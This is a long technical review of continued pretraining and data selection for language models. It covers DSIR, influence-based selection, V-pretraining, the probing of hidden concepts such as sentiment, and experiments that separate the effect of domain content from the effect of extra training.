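The logarithm of $w$ is Moore and Lewis's score with the sign reversed and without the division by length, so it depends on document length. To reduce this dependence, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) also tests a version of DSIR that averages the log weight over each document. Length matters less in the 2023 continued pretraining experiments because they used examples of a fixed length.

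Xie, Santurkar and colleagues tested DSIR on the same eight tasks as Gururangan and colleagues. For each task, they selected 25 million examples from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and continued training RoBERTa on them. The average F1 score was 82.2 without continued pretraining, 82.6 with random text from the Pile, 83.5 with DAPT and 83.8 with DSIR. Ranking texts with a simple classifier, trained to distinguish task text from Pile text, gave 83.7. The differences between DAPT, DSIR and the classifier are too small to show which is best, given the small test sets for ACL-ARC and Hyperpartisan. DSIR is more practical than DAPT because nobody has to assemble a domain corpus by hand.

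They also used bucket frequencies to measure how much closer the selected text was to the task text than random text was. Across eight selection methods, this measure correlated with average F1 (0.82), so it can be used as a quick check before any training. Eight methods are a small sample, though, and DSIR is designed to do well on this measure.

### Small and biased samples

Cross-entropy difference needs enough in-domain text to train a language model. Moore and Lewis had 48 million tokens, whereas the 500 RCT sentences come to roughly 13,000 words. That small sample contains few of the words that matter to the task, so a model trained on it gives poor scores to many relevant sentences.

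DSIR needs only counts, but these also become unreliable. Those 13,000 words yield about 26,000 words and pairs to spread over 10,000 buckets, and common words account for many of the 26,000. An empty bucket has an estimated frequency of zero, which gives a weight of zero to every text containing a word or pair that falls in it. Adding one to each bucket's count avoids this, but then 10,000 of the 36,000 total counts are artificial.

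Nearest-neighbor retrieval doesn't estimate frequencies, so it can work with very few query sentences. But it retrieves as many neighbors for an unusual sentence as for a typical one, so in a tiny sample the neighbors of a few unusual sentences can make up a large share of the retrieved text.

A biased sample causes a different problem, which a larger sample from the same source doesn't fix. Suppose 70 percent of the sampled movie reviews are about horror films, but the classifier must handle every genre equally. Resampling is designed to select text that is about 70 percent horror. A cutoff on cross-entropy difference can select an even larger share of horror, because the sentences that differ most from the pool score best.

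Xie, Santurkar and colleagues estimated how much a poor match hurts performance by using text selected for one task to train a model for another. Choosing the worst match for each task lowered F1 by 6 percent on average. Text selected for the other task in the same domain gave an average F1 of 82.9, compared with 81.2 for text selected for tasks in other domains, so a roughly suitable sample provides most of the benefit.

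Choosing text to match a narrow set of tasks can also hurt performance on other tasks. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, models trained on text chosen to resemble ten benchmarks did best on those ten. But they averaged 44.2 percent on 39 other benchmarks, while models trained on text from a general quality filter averaged 46.3 percent.

### Selection by effect on labeled examples

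Resemblance is only a stand-in for what the researcher wants, which is text that improves the final classifier. A few labeled examples make it possible to estimate that effect directly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the text-prediction loss on a candidate text, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises this loss fastest. Let $g_{\text{down}}$ be the gradient of the task loss on the labeled examples. A training step on the candidate moves the parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and for small steps

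$$L_{\text{down}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{down}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{down}}^{\top} g.$$

The candidate helps if the product $g_{\text{down}}^{\top} g$ is positive, whether or not the text looks like the task. In a two-parameter model with $g_{\text{down}} = (2,-1)$, a text with gradient $(1,0)$ has a product of 2, so a step with $\eta=0.01$ lowers the task loss by about 0.02. A text with gradient $(1,3)$ has a product of −1, so the same step raises the loss by about 0.01.

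Most recent methods of this kind, known as influence-based selection, choose labeled examples for fine-tuning. *ClusterUCB* (2025) describes one of them, LESS, which first trains the model briefly on a random subset and saves several versions during training. LESS then compares each candidate's gradient with the gradients of the target examples at every saved version and keeps the top few percent of candidates. It scales the gradients to equal magnitude before comparing them, which reduces a bias related to text length.

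A BERT-style classifier would also need a short initial run, because its output layer starts with random weights and the first task gradients are not very informative.

The main obstacle is computation, since the method needs a gradient for every candidate. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) calls this prohibitive for large models and computes the influence scores on a smaller one instead. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) swaps the roles of the two datasets, training on the target examples and using the losses on the candidates to estimate their influence. This avoids computing gradients for individual examples.

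Gradients can also guide the choice of unlabeled text without task labels. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, first estimate how strongly the model's predictions on general text depend on each parameter. They then choose medical documents whose gradients cover many directions, both among the parameters those predictions depend on most and among the rest. The aim is to learn the domain without losing general ability, but the selection score rewards variety in both groups and doesn't directly penalize changes to the first. In their tests on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, training on a billion selected tokens gave better medical performance and better general ability than training on 10 billion tokens with general text mixed in.

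### Changing the prediction target

Ke and Fanti (2026), in *Learning What to Predict*, use the product $g_{\text{down}}^{\top} g$ for a related purpose. Their method, V-pretraining, keeps the text the same and changes what the model has to predict from it. Ordinary next-token training gives the actual next token $w_t$ a target probability of 1. In V-pretraining, a small additional network, the designer, can shift part of this probability to other tokens that the model considers likely:

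$$q(v) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[v = w_t] + \alpha\, r(v).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[v=w_t]$ is 1 for the actual token and 0 otherwise, $r$ is a distribution the designer chooses over a short list of tokens, and $\alpha$ is the share of the target that comes from $r$. If $\alpha=0.2$ and $r$ is split evenly between the actual token "24" and the alternative "twenty", the target is 0.9 for "24" and 0.1 for "twenty".

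The designer learns to set targets that increase $g_{\text{down}}^{\top} g$, and the main model trains on those targets. The labeled examples never update the main model directly.

In the main language experiment, the unlabeled text was a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. The feedback came from 1,024 training examples of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. Ke and Fanti gave V-pretraining and ordinary continued pretraining the same training time on the same hardware. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the share of GSM8K test problems solved on the first attempt rose from 22.2 to 29.6 percent. (Their results table labels this row as MATH, a different benchmark, but the text says GSM8K.)

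That gain of 7.4 points comes from a single run. Over repeated runs, the older Qwen1.5 models gained 3.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.5 at 4 billion and 0.9 at 7 billion, with standard deviations of about 0.6 to 1.6 points. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only 0.8 points after Ke and Fanti removed text that closely matched GSM8K or MATH problems.

Other tests give some evidence that the feedback matters. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 percent with V-pretraining, 54.3 percent when random vectors replaced the feedback, and 57.6 percent when the softened targets came from the model's own predictions. V-pretraining beat the version using the model's own predictions by only 1.4 points, so much of the gain over ordinary training may come from softer targets.

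Ke and Fanti argue that the model can't take a shortcut by learning from the feedback labels, because no gradient from those examples updates it. But the labels shape the designer's targets, so label information still reaches the model indirectly. When labels are scarce, a fair comparison would fine-tune the model on the same 1,024 examples after ordinary continued pretraining. Ke and Fanti compare V-pretraining with direct fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned on a different set of problems.

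### Requirements, costs and labels

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | How label information can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated-TAPT | More text from the task's source | Collecting the text | Through the choice of what to collect |
| kNN-TAPT | Task text and a domain pool | Embedding and searching the pool | Through the choice of task text |
| Cross-entropy difference | Enough task text to train a language model | Two small models and a score for each sentence | Through the choice of task text |
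| DSIR | Task text and a broad pool | Counting words: 4.5 hours on 96 processor cores to select 100 million documents | Through the choice of task text |
| Influence-based selection | Labeled examples and a partly trained model | Usually a gradient for every candidate | Directly, through the task gradient |
| V-pretraining | Labeled examples and unlabeled text | 9% lower training speed and 16% more memory | Directly, through the prediction targets |

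Methods that select text by its resemblance to a task sample never use labels, but the sample itself can carry label information. If the sample contains only positive reviews, cross-entropy difference will favor text that praises things. If it contains only the preferred responses from a preference dataset, the selected text may contain a lot of whatever raters like.

In influence-based methods, wrong labels affect the selection directly. If a binary classifier still gives both classes a probability of 50 percent, flipping an example's label exactly reverses its gradient. When a random share $\rho < 1/2$ of the labels is wrong, the average gradient is therefore multiplied by $1-2\rho$ but keeps its direction, apart from noise. With 20 percent wrong labels, the estimated effects are 0.6 times as large on average, and the ranking of candidate texts changes only through the added noise.

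Systematic errors, like those of the rater who misreads sarcasm, can change the direction. The method will then tend to favor text that makes the misreading easier to learn. *PRISM* (2026) may add another bias because it weights the target examples by the model's own preference between paired responses.

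## How predicting text can make a concept easier to read out

Continued pretraining uses no labels, but it often reduces the number of labels required later. The usual explanation involves hidden variables, which are facts about a text that affect many of its words without any one word stating them, such as the sentiment of a review. A model that tracks sentiment can better predict the reviewer's adjectives, so training that lowers the prediction loss also tends to strengthen the model's internal signal for sentiment. This signal helps prediction more often in domain text than in general text, so training on domain text should strengthen it more.

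### How much a hidden variable can save

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose one word in a review is always either "great" or "awful", with equal odds overall. A model that knows nothing about the review's sentiment can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Now suppose the word is "great" in 80 percent of positive reviews and "awful" in 80 percent of negative ones. Knowing the sentiment lowers the average loss to

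$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.500,$$

which saves 0.193 nats at that word. If one token in 10 is a word like this, the saving averages 0.019 nats per token. If only one in 1,000 is, as might happen in general web text, it averages 0.0002. Training on reviews then offers a hundred times as much benefit per token from representing sentiment.

Even 0.019 nats would be only about 1 percent of RoBERTa's masked loss on reviews, which was 1.93 after DAPT. A model could therefore get much better at tracking sentiment while its overall loss hardly changed, which is one reason the loss predicts task gains poorly.

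The 0.193-nat reduction in loss is also an upper limit, because the model has to infer the sentiment from earlier words. After a single "great", the review has an 80 percent chance of being positive, and the next such word is "great" with probability $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. This gives a loss of 0.627 nats, a reduction of only 0.066. The reduction grows as evidence builds up, so tracking sentiment lowers the loss more in long reviews than in single sentences.

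The same reasoning applies to every other variable that helps predict the text. The type of product and the reviewer's writing style also affect many words, perhaps more than sentiment does. Continued pretraining could therefore make an irrelevant variable stand out more than the one the labels describe.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) gave the best-known example of a network learning a hidden variable this way in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM, with a single layer of 4,096 units, to predict the next byte (roughly the next letter) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They used no sentiment labels and made one pass through the reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text, which took about a month on four GPUs.

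To find out what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues froze it, ran labeled reviews through it and trained a logistic regression classifier on the final values of its 4,096 units. They used an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero and so suits cases where few features matter. The L1 penalty worked better than the usual one when labels were very scarce, which suggested that the relevant information might be concentrated in a few units. When they compared the features' contributions, they found one unit that corresponded directly to sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30 percent of IMDb test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units together.

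A concept that sits in one unit takes very few labels to find. On the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from movie reviews, about a dozen labeled examples were enough to match baselines trained on the full dataset, and a few hundred beat every earlier result. On Yelp reviews, accuracy leveled off after about ten labels, and ten thousand times as many added little more than a percentage point. High salience reduced the number of labels needed here, but it didn't raise the accuracy that many labels could reach. With all 598,000 examples, the classifier reached 95.22 percent, slightly below the 95.64 percent of a linear classifier that used short word sequences.

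The unit also affects the text the network generates. When Radford and colleagues held it at a positive value, the network generated positive reviews, and at a negative value it generated mostly negative ones. The network was therefore using the signal for prediction, as the hidden-variable explanation requires. They say it is an open question why the network learned this unit, though they think sentiment probably helps predict reviews. They also suggest that the LSTM's unit-by-unit operations may encourage the network to represent a concept in one unit, so other architectures might spread it over many.

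This experiment is only indirect evidence for continued pretraining, because the network started from random weights. Burns and colleagues incorrectly cite it as a case of fine-tuning on reviews. The experiment also lacked a matching network trained on general text. The closest comparison was skip-thought, a sentence model trained on books. The review network beat the better version of skip-thought by 7.4 points on movie-review sentences and 8.3 on product reviews. It was only 0.9 points ahead at telling subjective from objective sentences, and 0.8 behind on a more general test of opinion polarity. The two models differ in many ways, but if the review network were simply better, its lead should have appeared on all four tasks, so the pattern fits an effect of the training text.

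### Frequency in the training text

Sentiment has obvious marker words. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tested the same mechanism on a hidden variable without any, which was whether the statements in a text are true. Each training example contained two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both answers were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that checks the first answer therefore knows whether to trust its memory for the second. When there are very many possible answers, this knowledge saves

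$$-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

nats at the second answer. The saving is largest at $\rho=0.5$, where it is 0.693, and at $\rho=0.99$ it is only 0.056.

A small one-layer transformer trained at $\rho=0.99$ memorized the facts within 1,000 batches, but a linear classifier on its activations couldn't separate true examples from false ones until about batch 7,500. At roughly the same time, the model started to lower its confidence in the correct second answer after a false first one. Raising $\rho$ delayed this stage, and it never occurred at $\rho=1$, where there are no false examples and so detecting them can't improve prediction. But in a simpler version with fixed attention, the separation appeared even at $\rho=1$, so a concept can sometimes become readable without improving prediction.

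The delay suggests that a model could memorize domain text during a short run of continued pretraining before a hidden variable becomes easy to read out. This is an extrapolation, because these models also started from random weights. Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism as probably one of several.

In larger models, too, concepts that are more frequent in the training text are easier to read out. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models from scratch on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an unmoderated forum full of abuse. They then trained classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head, one of the many small components of a transformer layer. With 25 percent 4chan text, average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than with none, and more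 heads were especially accurate. The average effect is small for such a large change in the training text, and there were only two training runs per mixture. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to represent the relation between a fact's subject and object linearly when the two appear together more often in the training text, and that this correlation is strong. Frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, so the correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than the 4chan experiment.

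### From next-word prediction to linear classification

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, formalized the link between prediction and classification. They first observe that many classification tasks can be turned into sentence completion. If ":)" is more likely than ":(" to follow a review, the review is probably positive. This rule is a linear classifier on the next-word probabilities, with a weight of 1 on ":)", −1 on ":(" and zero on every other word.

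Let $p^*_s$ be the list of true next-word probabilities after text $s$. A task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if some linear classifier on $p^*_s$, with no weight larger than $B$ in size, has a classification loss of at most $\tau$. Now take a language model whose prediction loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible, and let $\gamma$ be the share of the training corpus that the task's text makes up. The best linear classifier on the model's own predicted probabilities then has a loss of at most

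$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones raises the classification loss by at most the typical error in the classifier's score.
2. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the square of that error to $2B^2$ times the model's excess prediction loss on the text.
3. In the worst case, all the excess loss falls on the task's text, which multiplies it by $1/\gamma$.

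Saunshi and colleagues don't discuss continued pretraining, but it could shrink the square-root term in the formula. If the task's text goes from a thousandth of the corpus to a tenth and nothing else changes, that term becomes ten times smaller.

Rough arithmetic shows that the bound is too loose to predict actual accuracy. Suppose that after the words "This movie is", favorable adjectives are 20 percentage points more likely than unfavorable ones in positive reviews, and the reverse in negative ones. Under the hinge loss, a common classification loss, weights of $B=5$ then give a perfect classifier. A classifier that ignores the text has a hinge loss of 1, so the bound is useful only below 1. Even if the whole corpus were task text, this would require $\epsilon$ to be under 0.02 nats. DAPT alone lowered RoBERTa's masked loss on reviews by 0.17, so real models are probably much more than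 0.02 nats from optimal.

Another gap is that probes use a model's internal features, while the theorem concerns its output probabilities. To connect them, Saunshi and colleagues assume that the term in the model's output formula that makes the probabilities add up to 1 has a particular quadratic form. The internal features would then have an exact linear relation to a summary of the predicted probabilities. In GPT-2, the best linear fit left 18 percent of that summary unexplained on IMDb and 39 percent on AG News, so the relation holds only loosely.

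Their experiments support the sentence-completion idea itself more strongly. They trained linear classifiers on a frozen GPT-2 model, giving each classifier different information.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy on SST, 2 classes | Accuracy on AG News, 4 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6 | 83.8 |
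| 768 random mixtures of all word probabilities | 67.5 | 58.5 |
| All 768 internal features | 87.5 | 90.7 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model, for comparison | 91.4 | 94.5 |

A few well-chosen words carry most of the information the tasks need. The internal features do better still, and the theory doesn't explain why.

The theory does not help with a concept that has no effect on next-word probabilities. Suppose companies pay for some reviews, and the paid reviewers write exactly as other customers do. The same words are then equally likely to follow a paid review and an unpaid one, so no classifier on those probabilities can separate them, however well the model predicts. Training on more domain text gives the model no reason to represent the difference. The theorem also concerns the best classifier that exists and does not establish how many labels are needed to find it, which is what salience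 depends on.

### Measuring salience

Salience is how easily a little supervision can draw out a concept. It is still more of an intuition than a quantity, and Burns and colleagues, who use it to explain when weak supervision works, list a good definition of it as an open question. Researchers estimate it with three kinds of test.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen activations. For an activation vector $h$, it predicts that the concept is present with probability $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, using learned weights $w$ and a learned offset $b$. High accuracy on held-out text means the concept lies along some direction in the activations. Burns and colleagues trained probes on true labels for a set of language tasks and got 72 percent accuracy on average, compared with 82 percent for fine-tuning. They probed only the last layer, so some of the missing information may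 have been readable in earlier layers. Some may also have been encoded nonlinearly.

Accuracy with many labels can hide large differences in salience, which is why a second test trains the same probe on few labels. As an invented example, suppose a concept moves a model's activations by $m=1.5$ units in one direction for positive texts and by the same amount in the opposite direction for negative texts. The activations also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ dimensions. A simple probe that estimates the direction from the averages of $n$ labeled examples has an accuracy of about

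$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{m^2+d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With unlimited labels, the accuracy is 93 percent whatever $d$ is. With 20 labels, it is 91 percent if $d=10$ but only 64 percent if $d=768$, the number of features in GPT-2's smallest version. Continued pretraining could therefore make a concept much easier to learn from 20 labels without changing what a probe achieves with thousands.

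The third test is few-shot prompting, which puts a few labeled examples in the model's input and has it predict the next label, with no training. Burns and colleagues tried prompts with five examples on seven tasks. The small models did poorly, while the largest performed almost as well as fine-tuning on many of them. Prompting requires the model to infer the task from the examples and express its answer in words. A small model can fail at either step even when a probe can easily read out the concept.

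*Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with versions of the same models after post-training, which turns them into assistants. The models' answers about a text's authorship changed, but probes on the text's tokens could still recover information about authorship, and their accuracy changed little. To locate the source of the change in the answers, the researchers copied activations from one version of a model into the other. From the middle of the network onward, the change came from the positions after the text, where the model forms its answer. A drop in prompted accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a concept has become less available.

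A powerful probe can also overstate what a model encodes, because the probe may learn the task itself. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which tests whether a domain-adapted model encodes signs of dementia, therefore uses logistic regression and checks it against random labels. An untrained network is another useful baseline. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), probes for linguistic features were considerably less accurate on BERT with random weights than on the trained model. In the same paper, linear probes were slightly less accurate than small nonlinear networks, so a linear probe misses some information, though apparently not much.

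### Probing the same model before and after

Only a few studies probe the same model before and after continued pretraining, and the most direct one uses BERT. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* continued BERT's masked training on the unlabeled text of several datasets, excluding the test sets. It then trained linear probes for each task on 100 to 1,000 labels. The scores below are averaged over that range.

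| Task | Measure | BERT | After continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of movie reviews | Accuracy | 81.4 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment140: sentiment of tweets | Accuracy | 71.8 | 77.5 |
| Wiki Toxic: abusive discussion comments | F1 | 50.1 | 54.7 |
| Civil Comments: abusive news comments | F1 | 23.6 | 25.9 |

The BERT model itself never trained on labels, so these gains show that the concepts became easier to read out, at least for probes with a few hundred labels. None of the probes used 20 labels or fewer, where salience should matter most.

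The improvement depends on which activations the probe uses. The figures above come from averaging all the token activations in the last layer. When the probe used only the special token that BERT places at the start of a text, accuracy on IMDb rose from 78.5 to 89.4 percent, almost twice the gain seen with the average. Part of that larger gain may reflect information moving to the first token, since in the original model the probe was less accurate with that token than with the average.

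A BERT model trained from random weights on the reviews alone also learned sentiment, but it took much longer. It scored 61.6 percent after 20 passes over the reviews, 61.7 after 40 and 84.1 after 80. The original BERT reached 86.7 after 20 further passes. General pretraining had probably already given it much of what the probe needed, and training on the reviews made that easier to find. The late jump in the model trained from scratch resembles the delay that Ravfogel and colleagues saw, but three measurements aren't enough to tell whether the cause is the same.

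*Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* also tested every adapted model on every task. Training on text from the wrong domain sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The gain was larger when more of the task's words and short phrases appeared in the training corpus, with a rank correlation of 0.74. This fits the idea that a concept must affect the text often enough to be worth representing, but overlapping vocabulary can also help in other ways, such as by teaching the model unfamiliar words.

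Research on customer-service dialogue has similar findings, though their cause is less certain. Wu, Hoi and colleagues (2020), in *TOD-BERT*, continued BERT's training on about 100,000 dialogues about tasks such as booking restaurants. *Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models* (2020) later compared frozen general models with versions trained on dialogue, and found that dialogue training gave more informative representations. But one version of TOD-BERT was also trained to match each conversation to its real reply, so text prediction may not fully explain its results.

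For larger and newer models, researchers have looked at the weights more than at particular concepts. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) studied continued pretraining on mathematics, code and other domains by splitting each weight matrix into directions and strengths. Training changed the directions but hardly changed the strengths. They could undo up to 60 percent of the updates to attention heads without a measurable loss of quality. The useful changes seem to be concentrated in part of the network, but we can't tell from a weight matrix which concepts those changes made easier to read out.

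## Whether the gains come from domain content or extra training

If continued pretraining works by making domain concepts stand out, its gains should depend on what the text is about. But a model that goes through DAPT or TAPT also receives many extra updates and adapts to texts of a certain length and layout. In some experiments, it also trains on the test texts without their labels. Any of these could raise a score without the model learning much about the domain.

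These explanations predict different results. If relevant content matters, text from the right domain should help more than other text after the same amount of training. If extra gradient steps matter, perhaps because the original training stopped too early, any ordinary text should help. If adjusting to format and length matters, short off-topic texts should prepare a model for short inputs better than long papers do. If exposure to the test inputs matters, unlabeled test texts should help more than other texts from the same task.

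### Text from the wrong domain

Gururangan and colleagues tested the effect of extra training steps by fine-tuning, for each task, a DAPT model adapted to a domain with a very different vocabulary. This model had received as many updates as the one adapted to the task's own domain.

| Task | Wrong domain | RoBERTa | Wrong-domain text | Right-domain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | Reviews | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
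| RCT | Reviews | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 |
| ACL-ARC | News | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| SciERC | News | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| Hyperpartisan | Computer science | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 |
| AG News | Computer science | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Helpfulness | Biomedical | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 |
| IMDb | Biomedical | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 |

Continued pretraining on wrong-domain text lowered five scores, left one unchanged and raised two. The largest drop was on Hyperpartisan, which has only 65 test items. On the other seven tasks, wrong-domain text raised scores by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 2.9 for right-domain text. Extra training alone therefore explains little of the average gain.

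Extra training may explain some of the gains on the two computer science tasks. Continued pretraining on news text raised scores by 3.4 points on ACL-ARC and 1.9 on SciERC, compared with 12.4 and 3.5 for domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). Judging by the spread between seeds, the news gain is only about one standard error on ACL-ARC but about two on SciERC. RoBERTa had already trained on a lot of news, so these two runs come closest to training it for longer on its original data.

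The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Gururangan and colleagues deliberately chose distant domains, and distant text can do harm that hides a benefit from the extra steps. When they used news, a closer match, for the review tasks, the scores were 65.5 on Helpfulness and 95.0 on IMDb, almost the same as with no extra pretraining. Second, the out-of-domain text differed from the in-domain text in length and layout as well as topic. The two ChemProt models trained for the same number of steps, but one drew on 2.1 billion tokens of reviews and the other on 7.6 billion tokens of biomedical text.

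In a second control, Gururangan and colleagues ran TAPT on one task's text and then fine-tuned on the other task in the same domain. Compared with TAPT on the task's own text, scores fell by 2.2 points on ChemProt, 3.3 on ACL-ARC, 0.6 on RCT and 0.2 on SciERC. The ChemProt score was 80.4, below that of the original RoBERTa, even though RCT's text provided at least four times as many training passages as ChemProt's. On SciERC, however, TAPT on ACL-ARC's text still raised the score by 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 for TAPT on SciERC's own text.

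Continued pretraining on another task's text worked better in *AfroXLMR-Social* than it did between RCT and ChemProt. The *AfroXLMR-Social* datasets all contain social media posts, so they share a format and much of their vocabulary, whereas RCT and ChemProt use biomedical abstracts for quite different purposes.

### Relevance and training length in the retrieval results

The retrieval experiments can't separate the effect of relevance from that of training length. On RCT, the model trained for 1,100 steps with 50 neighbors per task sentence and for 9,000 steps with 500. Both step counts match 100 passes over the corresponding corpus in batches of 2,048, so adding neighbors lengthened the training. The small rise in score could come from the added neighbors, the added steps or both.

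Curated task text gives a fairer comparison because it beat 500 neighbors with almost the same number of steps and beat DAPT with fewer. So on RCT, closeness to the task mattered even when training was about equally long.

Zhukova and colleagues made a similar check on their chemical-plant logs. They extended TAPT from 20 passes to 80 so that it took about as long as training with retrieved neighbors. The best version trained with neighbors still did slightly better.

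Corpus size complicates the results of *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* in the same way. Gains rose with the overlap in words and phrases between task and corpus, but the seven corpora ranged from 56,000 to 100 million words, and their size affected both the overlap and the number of training updates. A second measure compares how often each phrase occurs, so it should depend less on corpus size. Its correlation with the gains was weaker, at 0.57, but reached 0.80 on tasks with two classes, so the corpus's relevance to the task probably accounts for part of the pattern.

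### Starting without general pretraining

Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, asked how much of pretraining's benefit depends on outside text. They used ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model that learns to spot which words in a text another network has replaced. For each of 10 datasets, they started from random weights, pretrained on the dataset's own training text and then fine-tuned on the same examples with labels. As a control, they pretrained another model on a random sample of Wikipedia the same size as the dataset. They set pretraining to a million steps for each model, so it repeated the small datasets many times.

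| Dataset | Random weights | Wikipedia sample | Own text | Standard ELECTRA | Standard, then TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.75 | 93.51 | 94.34 | 93.72 | 94.07 |
| QQP: duplicate questions | 82.93 | 89.16 | 90.66 | 90.34 | 90.64 |
| Jigsaw: toxic comments | 97.83 | 98.35 | 98.49 | 98.53 | 98.48 |
| MNLI: whether one sentence implies another | 65.49 | 78.64 | 78.39 | 82.29 | 79.26 |
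| Sentiment140: tweets | 63.75 | 65.52 | 67.04 | 66.95 | 65.65 |
| PAWS: paraphrases | 50.00 | 97.42 | 97.53 | 97.30 | 97.85 |
| DBpedia: topics | 98.59 | 99.18 | 99.22 | 99.11 | 99.23 |
| Discovery: linking words | 17.00 | 22.47 | 22.38 | 24.55 | 23.58 |
| Yahoo: topics of answers | 61.94 | 64.37 | 65.26 | 64.55 | 65.05 |
| Amazon: product sentiment | 93.86 | 95.82 | 96.27 | 96.13 | 96.16 |

(The scores are accuracies, except for a correlation on Sentiment140 and a ranking score on Jigsaw.)

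Pretraining on the task's own text beat the standard model on seven datasets, although the standard model had trained on far more text, and it beat pretraining on the Wikipedia sample on eight. But on average, the Wikipedia sample gave 83 percent as much improvement over random weights as the task's own text did. A model that starts from random weights can apparently get most of the benefit from pretraining on any ordinary prose, with relevant text adding a smaller amount.

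Continued pretraining starts from a model that already has that practice, so the 83 percent doesn't carry over to DAPT or TAPT. The TAPT column is closer to the usual case, and it is mixed. A hundred further passes over relevant text raised six scores and lowered four, with a loss of 3 points on MNLI. (The same ten TAPT figures appear again in the paper's table for RoBERTa, probably because someone copied them from one table to the other.)

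Krishna and colleagues also tested whether a model benefits from pretraining on the exact inputs it will be fine-tuned on. They split four datasets into random halves, pretrained a model on each half and fine-tuned each model on both. Pretraining and fine-tuning on the same half gave no consistent advantage over using different halves. On QQP, however, the model pretrained on one half scored about 4 points higher than the model pretrained on the other, whichever half they used for fine-tuning. The halves came from the same distribution, so the gap must come from chance in the split or in the pretraining run. Chance could also affect other comparisons of single pretraining runs, including the 2020 experiments, which used one DAPT run per domain.

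### Format and layout

The best evidence that layout matters also comes from Krishna and colleagues. They pretrained each model on a single dataset and tested it on GLUE, a collection of general language tasks. A model pretrained on MNLI's text scored 78.3, and one with random weights scored 53.2. When they shuffled MNLI's sentences before pretraining, the score fell to 62.8. They then rearranged the shuffled sentences so that each followed one with similar words, without restoring the original pairs, and the score recovered to 76.3. Many GLUE tasks compare two sentences, so seeing related sentences side by side during pretraining may help. But the original order isn't always best, since shuffling DBpedia's sentences raised the score from 70.4 to 72.8.

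Whether TAPT helps can depend on how fine-tuning presents the task to the model. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that TAPT generally improved ordinary classifiers on seven of eight single-sentence tasks. It helped less with prompt-based fine-tuning, where the model reads the input inside a template and fills in a word that stands for the label. With fixed templates and all the labels, TAPT lowered the score on 11 of 16 tasks. The largest drop was on a test of grammatical acceptability, from 54.7 to 44.0.

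The unlabeled text was just as relevant to the prompted models as to the ordinary ones, so relevance can't explain the difference. Training on bare sentences may have made the model worse at handling a template. Dubey instead pretrained Mistral 7B on whole prompts, including the instructions and class names, and accuracy improved without any labeled examples. Dubey didn't compare this with pretraining on prompts for unrelated tasks, so the gain may have come from learning the layout, the subject matter or both.

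### Exposure to the test inputs

Dubey's experiment tested this explanation. In each trial, the test set and a separate sample of unlabeled texts were the same size. One copy of the model continued pretraining on the unlabeled sample, and another continued pretraining on the test texts without their labels. Both were then trained on the same labeled examples and evaluated on the same test set. A third copy skipped the extra pretraining.

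If exposure to test inputs explained the gains, the copy pretrained on the test text should have outperformed the copy pretrained on independent text. Its average advantage ranged from −0.39 to 0.48 points across the 16 combinations of model and sample size, with a mean of about 0.01. The gain from the extra pretraining was far larger in every combination. Averaged over settings, pretraining on the test text did better on 12 tasks and pretraining on independent text did better on 13, all by less than a point. The result was the same for Mistral, and for GPT-2 when Dubey deliberately overtrained it.

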